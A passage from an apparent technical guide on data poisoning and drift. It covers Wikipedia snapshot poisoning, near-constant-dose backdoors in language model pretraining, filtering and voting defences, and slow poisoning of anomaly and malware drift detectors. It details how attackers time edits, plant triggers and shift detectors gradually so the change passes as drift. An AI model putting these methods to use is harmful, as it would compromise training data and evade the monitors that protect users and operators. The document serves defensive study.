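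The figure that attackers could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia comes from this study, whose researchers calculated it without making any edits. They used 18 months of edit history to measure how long bad edits lasted before someone reverted them, and they predicted when the copying process would reach each article. To succeed, a malicious edit had to be made before the article was copied and still be there when the copying happened. The 6.5% is the average chance of this across all articles, using the timing that gave the attacker the best result.

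They expected limits on editing rates and bans on internet addresses to keep a real attacker below this figure, but they also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article. The NSA and its partners repeat the figure without these qualifications, as what malicious actors could achieve. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

Wikipedia could protect the copies used as training data by making a malicious edit have to survive longer before it is included. Moderators took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism on the English Wikipedia. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit to land just before an article was copied, and the researchers estimate that about 90% of articles would be safe from a malicious edit (1 − 2.5/24). Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any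 corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Moderators would undo 90% of malicious edits in that time, compared with 50% in a five-minute wait.

Both methods rely on moderators noticing the edit, so they protect less in small languages and on articles that few people watch. They do not protect against a change that looks harmless to a human reader. An attacker with many accounts could also keep restoring the edit.

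| Weakness | Control that answers it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The content behind a link changes after collection | A hash for each item, checked at download | Poison that was there when the curator computed the hash |
| A scheduled copy captures an edit before moderators undo it | Random copying order, or a delay with trusted corrections | Edits that moderators miss or do not recognise as harmful |
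| An open web crawl has no trusted original | Agreement across many sites, or leaving the source out | Poison from an attacker who controls many sites |
| Somebody changes the data after download | Signed storage that keeps old entries | Changes by an insider with a valid key |

### Filtering what remains

A filter examines the data, whether a pretraining set or a fresh batch of user ratings, and removes whatever looks suspicious. Simple filters check for odd word frequencies or use a language model to review each example. Others use a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes when it processes an example. In the spectral signature method, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the developer first trains a model on the unfiltered data and records its representation of each example. Poisoned examples that share a trigger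 often differ from the rest along some direction in these representations. The developer removes the examples that stand out and trains again.

These controls depend on the poison looking different from clean data, and an attacker can try to reduce that difference. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed attacks on models that predict a number, such as a price. The attacks do less damage in exchange for a lower risk of detection, and they got past existing defences.

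Most of those defences also require the defender to specify what fraction of the data is poisoned, which defenders rarely know in practice. TRIM, for example, repeatedly selects the subset of the data that the model fits best and trains on that. If such a filter is set to drop 10% of the data but only 2% is poisoned, it throws away good examples, probably including the unusual ones that the model most needs. If 20% is poisoned, at least half of the poison stays. In some of the tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Their method, BayesClean, needs no estimate of the fraction. It rejects points according to where they fall within the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and it beat earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and there were many poisoned points.

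Filters have similar trouble with language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) presented a poisoning attack on fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. They suggest also inspecting the model's internals and auditing it after training. Filters are still worth running against cruder attacks. Two of the same methods, a word-frequency check and review by a language model, caught every poisoned sample in an older backdoor dataset. The NSA and its partners seem right to call the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor".

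### Why 250 documents can matter more than a percentage

How good a filter has to be depends on how much poisoned data a model can train on without harm. Researchers used to express this amount mostly as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer, because an attacker would have to plant a great deal of text to reach even 0.1% of a huge dataset. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption that this amount grows with the dataset by pretraining language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

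The team trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

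The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

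This is strong evidence, but only about a narrow case. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning and preference training. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived those steps, but with a much larger dose of poison. Draganov and colleagues found that the success of their attack depended on the percentage of data poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents.

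Still, a developer cannot safely rely on a rule that accepts a dataset if less than a fixed percentage of it looks suspicious. Even a limit of 0.001% would allow 2.6 million poisoned tokens into the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, about six times as many as the attack needed. The number allowed also grows with the dataset.

Spot checks have the same problem. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, that training set holds roughly 155 million documents. A team that reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. A filter that scans every document does better, but if it catches 90% of the poison, an attacker can compensate by planting 2,500 documents instead of 250. That takes ten times the work, which may or may not deter the attacker.

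The results also cast doubt on advice from the NSA and its partners, who suggested in May 2025 adding more clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, mixing extra clean data in with the poison barely helped. Training on clean data after the poison worked somewhat better, slowly weakening a different backdoor in a smaller test.

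Rate limits and bans might keep an attacker far below the 6.5% estimated for Wikipedia, but 250 documents would be fewer than one in 20,000 of the English edition's articles.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Robust training accepts that some poison will get through and limits what it can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to put a guaranteed number on that limit for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Their method has three steps:

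1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of *k* groups. The rule may use only the example itself, so that adding one example never moves another. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by *k*.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group, fixing all random choices so that the same data always gives the same model.
3. For each new input, every model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

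Adding or removing one training example changes one group, and therefore at most one model and one vote. If a vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the margin between them shrinks by two. The number of added or removed examples that the result can tolerate is therefore half the margin, with a correction for ties:

ρ = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up. *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the developer calculates the formula for each rival class and takes the lowest result.

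Suppose the travel company trains 50 models to recognise refund requests, and a customer's message gets 34 votes for "refund" and 16 for "other". Changing nine votes would produce a 25–25 tie. If ties go to "refund", the answer stays the same, and ρ is 9. If ties go to "other", ρ is (34 − 16 − 1)/2 = 8.5, rounded down to 8. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one group and may put the new one in another. In either case, altering four examples cannot change the result.

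The company does not need to know whether its data contains poison, or what the poison looks like. If attackers added no more than eight examples, the company would have got the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, so long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without the poison. The guarantee does not show that the answer is correct, and it applies to one message at a time. For a message that splits the models 26 to 24, it covers at most one added example (ρ ≤ 1).

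The method costs accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi reported these results, where the last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer:

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
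| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

A model can learn to recognise digits from a few dozen examples, so the data can support thousands of models. Photographs are harder to learn, and going from 50 models to 250, which left each with about 200 photographs, worsened both accuracy and the guarantee. The figures improve a great deal if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the images. Levine and Feizi's method for this case tolerated 392 changed labels on the same photographs with 89% accuracy. A company that trusts its own customer messages but pays outsiders to label them would be in this position.

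Making each model narrower can reduce the computing needed to train many of them. Wang and Feizi narrowed the models further as their number grew, and tested the result on 1.28 million small images. Training 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours in total, against 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. However, producing predictions was up to eight times slower, and a busy service would face that delay on every request.

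Later work has improved the guarantee without changing its basic form. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several overlapping groups. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, voting schemes of this kind combined with the most data-efficient learner are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Large further gains would then require models that need fewer examples, rather than better voting schemes.

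ρ is a number of examples, so it can be compared with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. It can't exceed half the number of models, so a guarantee against 250 added documents would take at least 500 models in complete agreement, which is hardly practical for language models. But the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to compromise a model, whereas in the pretraining experiments 100 documents were not enough. If 250 documents were spread evenly over 50 groups, each group would get only five, so voting may protect against real attacks much larger than those the guarantee covers.

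Voting is also harder to apply to text, where a model makes a new choice at every token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) split a set of human preference data into 20 parts, trained a language model on each, and had the models vote on every token. With one poisoned sample, the basic method could guarantee the first 20 to 26 tokens of an answer, about a sentence. The guaranteed length fell to 8 tokens as the number of poisoned samples rose. These guarantees cover poisoning in the preference data but not in the pretraining text.

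*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes another kind of robust training, called defensive poisoning. It aims to train a language model so that backdoors stop working, even when the developer doesn't know the attacker's trigger or intended behaviour. According to the paper, an earlier training method for text generation required the developer to know the intended behaviour.

### Testing the finished model

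Testing the trained model is the last chance to detect poisoning before release. For image classifiers, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger that activates a backdoor. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign ordinary images to that class. If a tiny patch is enough for only one class, that class probably has a backdoor. Pruning the network and then fine-tuning it weakens many backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

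Triggers are much harder to search for in language models, because a trigger could be any phrase or even a topic. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the model for strange behaviour instead. In their tests, asking the model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, worked well on the basic version of their attack. A second model judged the results and flagged a problem in every evaluation, but it also flagged one in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one. Direct questioning did substantially worse when the poisoned behaviour appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues consider access to the model's internals more promising, for instance to compare its internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

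OWASP advises recording a checksum of a model's approved parameters once the model has passed its tests, then checking the parameters against that checksum before deployment and at every update. Checking the parameters alone is not enough, because an attacker can also change how the model behaves by altering its configuration files, code or tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

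## Detecting drift and telling it from slow poisoning

Operators usually respond to drift by retraining, which can let poisoned data in. They therefore have to work out what caused a change as well as detect it, and finding the cause is much harder.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a customer's message, and *y* the correct output. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be factored in two ways:

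P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*)

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct output given the input *x*, and P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of the input *x* given that *y* is the correct output. Statisticians name types of drift after the factor that changes.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. In December the travel assistant gets more questions about ski transfers, but each question still has the same right answer.
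- **Label shift** is a change in P(*y*) while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Suppose the company uses a model to pick out refund requests. During an airline strike their share of all messages rises from 10% to 40%, although people word them as they always did.
- **Concept shift** is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the relation between inputs and correct outputs. When the company shortens its free-cancellation period, the same question about the same booking gets a new right answer.

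Real changes often mix these types. When a data feed switches from miles to kilometres, the recorded distances get larger, and the same number now stands for a shorter distance. The NSA and its partners define drift as a change in the statistical properties of the input data, which is covariate shift. But their list of causes includes a change in how inputs relate to outputs, which is concept shift.

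A monitor that examines only inputs can detect covariate shift, and usually label shift too, since a wave of refund requests changes the mix of messages. It will miss a pure concept shift, such as a change to the cancellation rule, because customers may keep sending the same questions.

### Comparing inputs from two periods

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two sets of data. For a single number, such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For a share, a simpler test divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error.

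The test result depends heavily on the amount of data. If the share of messages about flights rises from 50% to 52% between two weeks with 1,000 messages each, the difference is 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 messages a week, the same difference is almost nine standard errors, so the test raises an alarm even though the change may make no practical difference to the assistant.

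The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead. The operator sorts the data into bins, such as topics, and calculates

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is a bin's share of the new data, *q* is its share of the comparison data, and the sum runs over all bins. No term can be negative, because *p* − *q* and ln(*p*/*q*) always have the same sign. The index is zero only if every share is the same. A common convention from credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change.

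The choice of comparison data matters a great deal for slow changes. Suppose flights make up 50% of the travel company's messages, and the share rises by two percentage points a week until it reaches 70% after ten weeks. With two bins, flights and everything else, comparing the first week with the week before gives

(0.52 − 0.50) ln(0.52/0.50) + (0.48 − 0.50) ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0016

The tenth week scores 0.0019 against the ninth, so every weekly comparison gives about 0.002. Comparing the tenth week with the original data gives

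(0.70 − 0.50) ln(0.70/0.50) + (0.30 − 0.50) ln(0.30/0.50) ≈ 0.17

The weekly comparison never comes near 0.1, while the fixed comparison passes it in the eighth week. Adding up the weekly scores doesn't help, because they total only 0.017. For small changes, PSI grows roughly with the square of the change, so the scores for ten small steps add up to far less than the score for one change of the same total size.

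Random variation makes the weekly comparison even less useful. With two bins and 1,000 messages a week, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.002. A fixed baseline picks up the slow rise, but it also keeps raising alarms about harmless changes that the operator has already accepted. Operators then tend to reset the baseline, usually after retraining, which means a slow change can start again from zero.

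### Monitoring the error rate

Error-rate monitors track how often the model is wrong, so they can detect concept shift. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), for example, calculates the error rate *e* after *i* predictions and its standard deviation *s* = √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*i*). It records the values of *e* and *s* when their sum is lowest, and signals drift when the current *e* + *s* exceeds the recorded *e* plus three times the recorded *s*. A variant, EDDM, measures the number of predictions between errors, which makes it more sensitive to slow change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part.

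These monitors require the right answers, which often arrive late or not at all. The travel company could have staff check a sample of conversations. If it uses customers' ratings instead, any false ratings that people send will also go into the monitor's data.

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) ran all three monitors on models that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. With one ensemble of models, EDDM raised no alarms on clean data and 15 after the researchers randomly changed 40% of the training labels. With a single decision tree, it raised 13 alarms in both cases.

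The tree is a poor test of the monitor, though. Its scores, including its 94.2% accuracy, matched those of a model that gives every input the most common label, and changing 40% of the labels did not affect them. Another model in the study was only 5.8% accurate even without poisoning. The results are weak evidence about how good these monitors are, but they illustrate that the number of alarms may be a poor guide to whether anyone has tampered with the data.

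### Recalibration, retraining and fallback

Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs without retraining it. To correct for label shift, the operator can multiply the model's odds for a class by the ratio of the class's new overall odds to its old ones. Suppose the refund model gives a message a 30% chance of being a refund request. If refund requests rise from 10% to 40% of messages, their overall odds go from 1/9 to 2/3, a sixfold increase. The message's odds therefore rise from 3/7 to 18/7, or a probability of 72%.

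This correction depends on an accurate estimate of the new share, which an attacker could distort by flooding the service with messages. But the operator can undo the correction by changing one number. This kind of recalibration can't repair a concept shift, because the model would still apply the old cancellation rule.

When drift changes the rule a model should follow, retraining can teach it the new one. The NSA and its partners recommend updating models regularly with current data, and warn that small losses of accuracy can grow into large ones if operators ignore them. They let operators decide how often to check for drift, but want continuous monitoring in areas such as healthcare, where operators should catch drift before it affects patients.

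A fallback keeps the service running while somebody investigates. The company might pass refund questions to staff, or have the assistant quote the current policy page instead of composing an answer. Returning to an earlier model is a fallback against poisoning, but it doesn't help when the rules have really changed, because the earlier model also predates the change.

Automatic retraining is risky because a drift alarm alone is enough to make the model learn from new data. If a program retrains the assistant whenever the PSI passes 0.1, an attacker who sends enough messages can decide when the company retrains and supply part of the data. The retrained model then treats the attacker's examples as normal. If the program also resets its baseline, it measures the attacker's next push against data that has already shifted.

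### The rule that gradual change means drift

The NSA and its partners advise operators that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack. They reason that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount.

Their own examples of drift include abrupt changes. A switch from miles to kilometres happens between one record and the next, and a merger can change who opens which files within days. An operator who applied the rule strictly would look for an intruder after a routine software update.

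The opposite mistake, treating a slow attack as drift, is more dangerous. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector that looks for unusual traffic in a backbone network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which traffic volumes normally vary together, and flags traffic that departs too far from them. The team used measurements taken every five minutes on the 12-site Abilene network.

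Their attacker controls one site and plans to flood a particular route in a denial-of-service attack. The attacker first sends junk traffic along that route so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. A week of poisoning that added 4% to the average traffic on the affected links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The researchers also tried a slower version, called "Boiling Frog", in which the junk traffic grows over several weeks. With increases of 5% a week over three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection.

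*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that the slow version of the attack needs far less junk traffic and takes only moderately longer, so an attacker may have good reason to go slowly. An increase of 5% a week looks like ordinary growth and would count as drift under the agencies' rule.

Using more principal components did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence that replaces ordinary PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values. Poisoning had much less effect on this method.

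Most gradual changes are probably drift, because every deployed system drifts and few are under attack. A rule that treats gradual change as drift may therefore be right most of the time. But if an operator stops investigating whenever a change is gradual, slow poisoning becomes the safest choice for an attacker.

### How far accepted points can move a mean

The speed of an attack also depends on how the system updates itself. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed this for a simple detector that security systems have used to find malicious network requests. The detector represents each request as a point and keeps the mean *c* of its training points. It accepts a new point *x* if the distance ‖*x* − *c*‖ is at most a fixed radius *r*. It uses accepted points to update the mean and discards rejected ones.

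The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request *A* that lies outside the radius. The attacker sends harmless-looking points that the detector accepts, and each one pulls the mean towards *A*. The best place for each point is the edge of the accepted region in the direction of *A*, at *x* = *c* + *ra*, where *a* is a unit vector pointing from the original mean to *A*.

If the detector keeps all its history, each new point has less influence than the one before. Starting from *n* clean points, the first attack point moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points the total movement is

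*r* (1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)) ≤ *r* ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

A detector that never discounts old data adapts poorly to drift, however, so operators often limit the window to *n* points. The simplest version gives each new point a weight of 1/*n* and reduces the weight of everything older to match. The new mean is *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*, so every attack point moves it by *r*/*n*, and *i* points move it by *ri*/*n*. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, concluded that a detector with a limited window isn't secure unless there is a limit on how much of its data an attacker can supply.

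To move the mean by *D* radii, the attacker needs *nD* points against the limited window and at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) against the full history. These are the approximate numbers for *n* = 1,000, with a last column that the next part of the argument explains:

| Distance to move the mean, in radii | Points needed, limited window | Points needed, full history | Minimum share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
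| 0.058 | 58 | 60 | 5.5% |
| 0.179 | 179 | 196 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 | 75% |

Keeping all history helps a great deal when the target is far outside the accepted region, but hardly at all when it is close. The two shortest distances come from Kloft and Laskov's tests, which used web requests to a German research institute and 20 known exploits. All 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the region, where the logarithm gives almost no protection.

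### When honest data pulls the mean back

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share *ν* of them, and honest users supply the rest. With the limited window, an attack point moves the mean forward by *r*/*n*. If the mean is already *D* radii from where it started, an honest point pulls it back by *rD*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when *ν* = (1 − *ν*)*D*, so the attacker can't expect to push the mean beyond

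*D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. Solving the formula for *ν* gives the minimum share the attacker needs, *ν* = *D*/(1 + *D*), which is in the last column of the table. Kloft and Laskov calculated a minimum of 15.2% for a simulated attack with one exploit, which succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

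If the detector keeps all its history, the mean approaches the same balance point, but more slowly. For a patient attacker, the share of data they control matters more than how much history the detector keeps.

For these results, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) assumes that the original training data is clean, the radius never changes, and the attacker knows the detector and its current mean. The attacker can add points but can't alter existing ones. The step is exactly *r*/*n* under the weighting rule described above, and *r*/*n* on average if the detector drops a random old point. If the detector drops the oldest point, the mean can move faster, because the first points dropped are clean ones that were slowing it down.

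The limit on what a minority attacker can achieve also assumes that honest points always pass and that their average never moves, meaning there is no real drift. If customers' behaviour changes in the direction the attacker wants, that change adds to the attacker's push, so the attacker has less distance to cover.

As the mean moves, some honest points may also fall outside the radius. The detector discards them, which increases the attacker's share of the points it accepts. Kloft and Laskov suggest limiting the false-alarm rate and restoring an earlier safe state when the rate exceeds the limit. If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and the limit is 1%, the maximum distance the attacker can move the mean rises only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.063 radii. But real drift can also cause false alarms, so this safeguard would sometimes discard a change that the detector needed to learn.

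A detector with a fixed radius discards any point too far from its mean, so an attacker can only shift it gradually. A sudden change is therefore a particularly poor sign of poisoning for this kind of detector.

### Poisoning a malware drift detector

Some security teams use drift detectors to choose which files a person should review and which to add to the next training set. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested what happens when an attacker targets both such a detector and the malware classifier it supports.

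They tested two detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the features from them. It measures how far the compressed file lies from the centre of each known class, relative to the typical distance for that class. Transcendent compares a file with the training files in its predicted class and checks that it doesn't also fit the other classes. It can work from an autoencoder or from the malware classifier itself.

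The simulated defender added the most unusual new files to the training set, then retrained both the classifier and the detector. An analyst also inspected the 500 most unusual files in a later month's collection. That is a generous amount of checking, about 8% of the 6,212 files in the Windows dataset (Bodmas) and 12% of the 4,103 in the Android dataset (Androzoo).

Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor without giving any file a false label. They made one harmless change to a set of benign programs, which the defender correctly labelled as benign and used for retraining. They then made the same change to malware. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier classified the malware as benign and the file was not among the analyst's 500 files. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data, and every file added in retraining was poisoned.

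Without a drift detector, adding 100 poisoned files to the 22,306 in the Bodmas training set let between 87% and 100% of the altered malware get past the classifier, depending on the model the attacker used to design the alteration. With a drift detector included, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful, as happened with CADE and with the version of Transcendent that uses an autoencoder.

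This happens because the autoencoder has to keep files distinct enough to reconstruct them. Room near the centre of the benign class is limited, so as poisoned files accumulate, the autoencoder learns to place files carrying the trigger further away. In one Bodmas test, their average distance from the benign centre grew from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In a larger autoencoder with more room, the distance fell slightly.

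A defender shouldn't rely on this effect, because an attacker can respond by using less poison. The study also covers only one round of retraining, so it doesn't show how well small doses would work over many rounds. Perhaps its most useful lesson for retraining, which comes from the setup, is that a program that picks the most unusual files for training will also pick an attacker's files if they look unusual enough. Checking the labels on those files won't reveal anything wrong.

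### Limits from the theory of continual learning

In June 2026, Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when a model that learns from one batch of data after another can recover from poison. They studied methods that limit how far each batch can move the parameters. After batch *t*, the training program chooses the parameters *w* that minimise

(average error on batch *t*) + ½ ‖*w* − *w*ₜ₋₁‖²

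where *w*ₜ₋₁ are the previous parameters. A set of weights inside the second term determines how strongly the program resists movement in each direction. If the resistance is too strong, the model ignores real drift. If it is too weak, the model follows every poisoned batch.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and whether they push the data in a consistent direction. A "frequent" attack poisons a fixed share of all batches, while an "infrequent" one poisons a fixed number, however long training continues. An attack is "bounded" if its size grows more slowly than the number of batches.

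| Frequency | Size | Consistent direction? | Can the error shrink towards zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with a check on successive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, and faster with weights chosen to resist the attack |

Slow poisoning belongs in the top row because it involves many small pushes in one direction. Hu and Duan found cases in which no choice of weights can guarantee recovery from such an attack, because the poison is statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change in the data. In those cases, any setting that reliably resists the attack would also stop the model from learning the legitimate change.

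This result rules out a guarantee that the error will disappear, but it doesn't mean that the attacker can do unlimited damage. It is consistent with Kloft and Laskov's finding that a minority attacker can keep a mean off centre by a limited amount. The result applies only to methods of this type, and other methods keep some old examples for comparison.

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose checking pairs of updates, because a single large update could come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch correcting earlier poison. Their check combines the last two updates to remove the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the program discards both updates and returns to the model from before them. They proved that the error then shrinks in linear regression when the attacker changes only the labels. The error due to poison grows with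 *K*²/*T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned batches and *T* the total number, so doubling the poisoned batches can quadruple it.

They also tested the check on image classifiers, dividing each of two datasets into 100 batches and poisoning ten. For CIFAR-100 they trained only the last layer of a pretrained model, and for CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch. The check found all the attacks in both datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable under attack, so someone watching only accuracy could have missed the poison.

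A method that mixes saved clean examples into each new batch coped better with the ten poisoned batches than a standard method without saved examples, but it did much worse than the methods that restrict movement when poisoning was frequent. The check on successive updates has a similar limitation because it flags peaks above a recent average. Like the weekly PSI, it is better at finding occasional large attacks than steady ones.

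### Evidence other than speed

When the data alone can't separate drift from poisoning, an operator needs information from elsewhere. In the earlier example, the travel company sees the share of flight questions rise from 50% to 70% over ten weeks. It can first look for a cause, such as a strike, a new route or a website change that sends more people to the assistant. A real cause should also show up in records that outsiders can't easily edit. If customers are asking more about flights because they are flying more, bookings should rise too.

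Who sent the messages is often more informative. To raise the share of messages about flights from 50% to 70% only by adding more of them, an attacker would have to send 40% of all messages by the end (0.6 × 50% + 40% = 70%). That volume should leave traces, such as many new accounts or a few very active ones. The company can exclude the suspicious accounts and recalculate the PSI. If the change disappears, those accounts caused it, although they could belong to a real group of new customers. If the change remains across old and new customers, countries and devices, drift becomes more likely.

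This test works less well when the attacker needs only a small share of the data. An attacker who targets one hotel's refund terms may need to change only the few conversations about that hotel, without affecting the overall mix of topics. To catch this, the operator would have to compare small groups separately, which leaves less data in each comparison and leads to more false alarms.

The arrangement of the new points can also help distinguish poisoning from drift. In Kloft and Laskov's attack, the most efficient points all lie at the edge of the accepted region and in the same direction. Genuine drift would normally scatter points around a new centre. A cluster of points that only just pass a filter therefore deserves attention. An attacker can make the pattern less obvious by placing points halfway to the edge, but each one then moves the mean half as far, so the attack needs twice as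 many.

Trusted labels can separate a concept shift from false labels. Staff can label a random sample of recent examples without seeing the labels that customers supplied. If the concept has shifted, the two sets should mostly agree. If customers label a provider excellent but staff find that it cancels half its bookings, the customers' labels are wrong, whether through malice or a faulty form. But this check would not catch the attack by Yang and colleagues, in which every label was correct.

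In some cases, the company still won't be able to tell drift from poisoning. It can then keep the suspicious data out of training while it investigates, and use a fallback for the questions most affected. If the change turns out to be drift, the assistant will have been outdated for a few more days or weeks, but if it was poisoning, the company will have avoided having to find every poisoned example and retrain the model without them.

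## How feedback from users and environments changes a system

Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant whether a booking is refundable, and it answers no. The customer presses thumbs-down and types that the hotel refunds anything cancelled within 48 hours. The company can log the rating and correction, turn them into training examples and adjust the assistant's parameters, which may change the answers all customers get. Alternatively, the assistant can save the correction as a note and read it when a similar question comes up. This leaves the parameters unchanged, and the change may take effect with the next message.

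On either path, the correction can change the assistant's answers without anyone checking with the hotel.

### Ratings, behaviour and task results

Few users rate a chatbot's responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained language models on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions in its Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with a Love reaction to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict how likely a response was to get one.

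Hearts are rare, which helps an attacker. Users normally leave about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, but a single account that leaves a heart on every message reaches 100 hearts in 100 messages.

Behaviour is much more plentiful. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Companies can also learn from what people write next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, using the comments and complaints users made in them. Some feedback comes from the environment instead, for example when a program records whether a booking went through or whether code ran.

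### From a comparison to a change in parameters

The formula that reward models use to predict preferences, introduced earlier, is called the Bradley–Terry model. With *r*(*x*, *y*) as the score of answer *y* to request *x*, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B))

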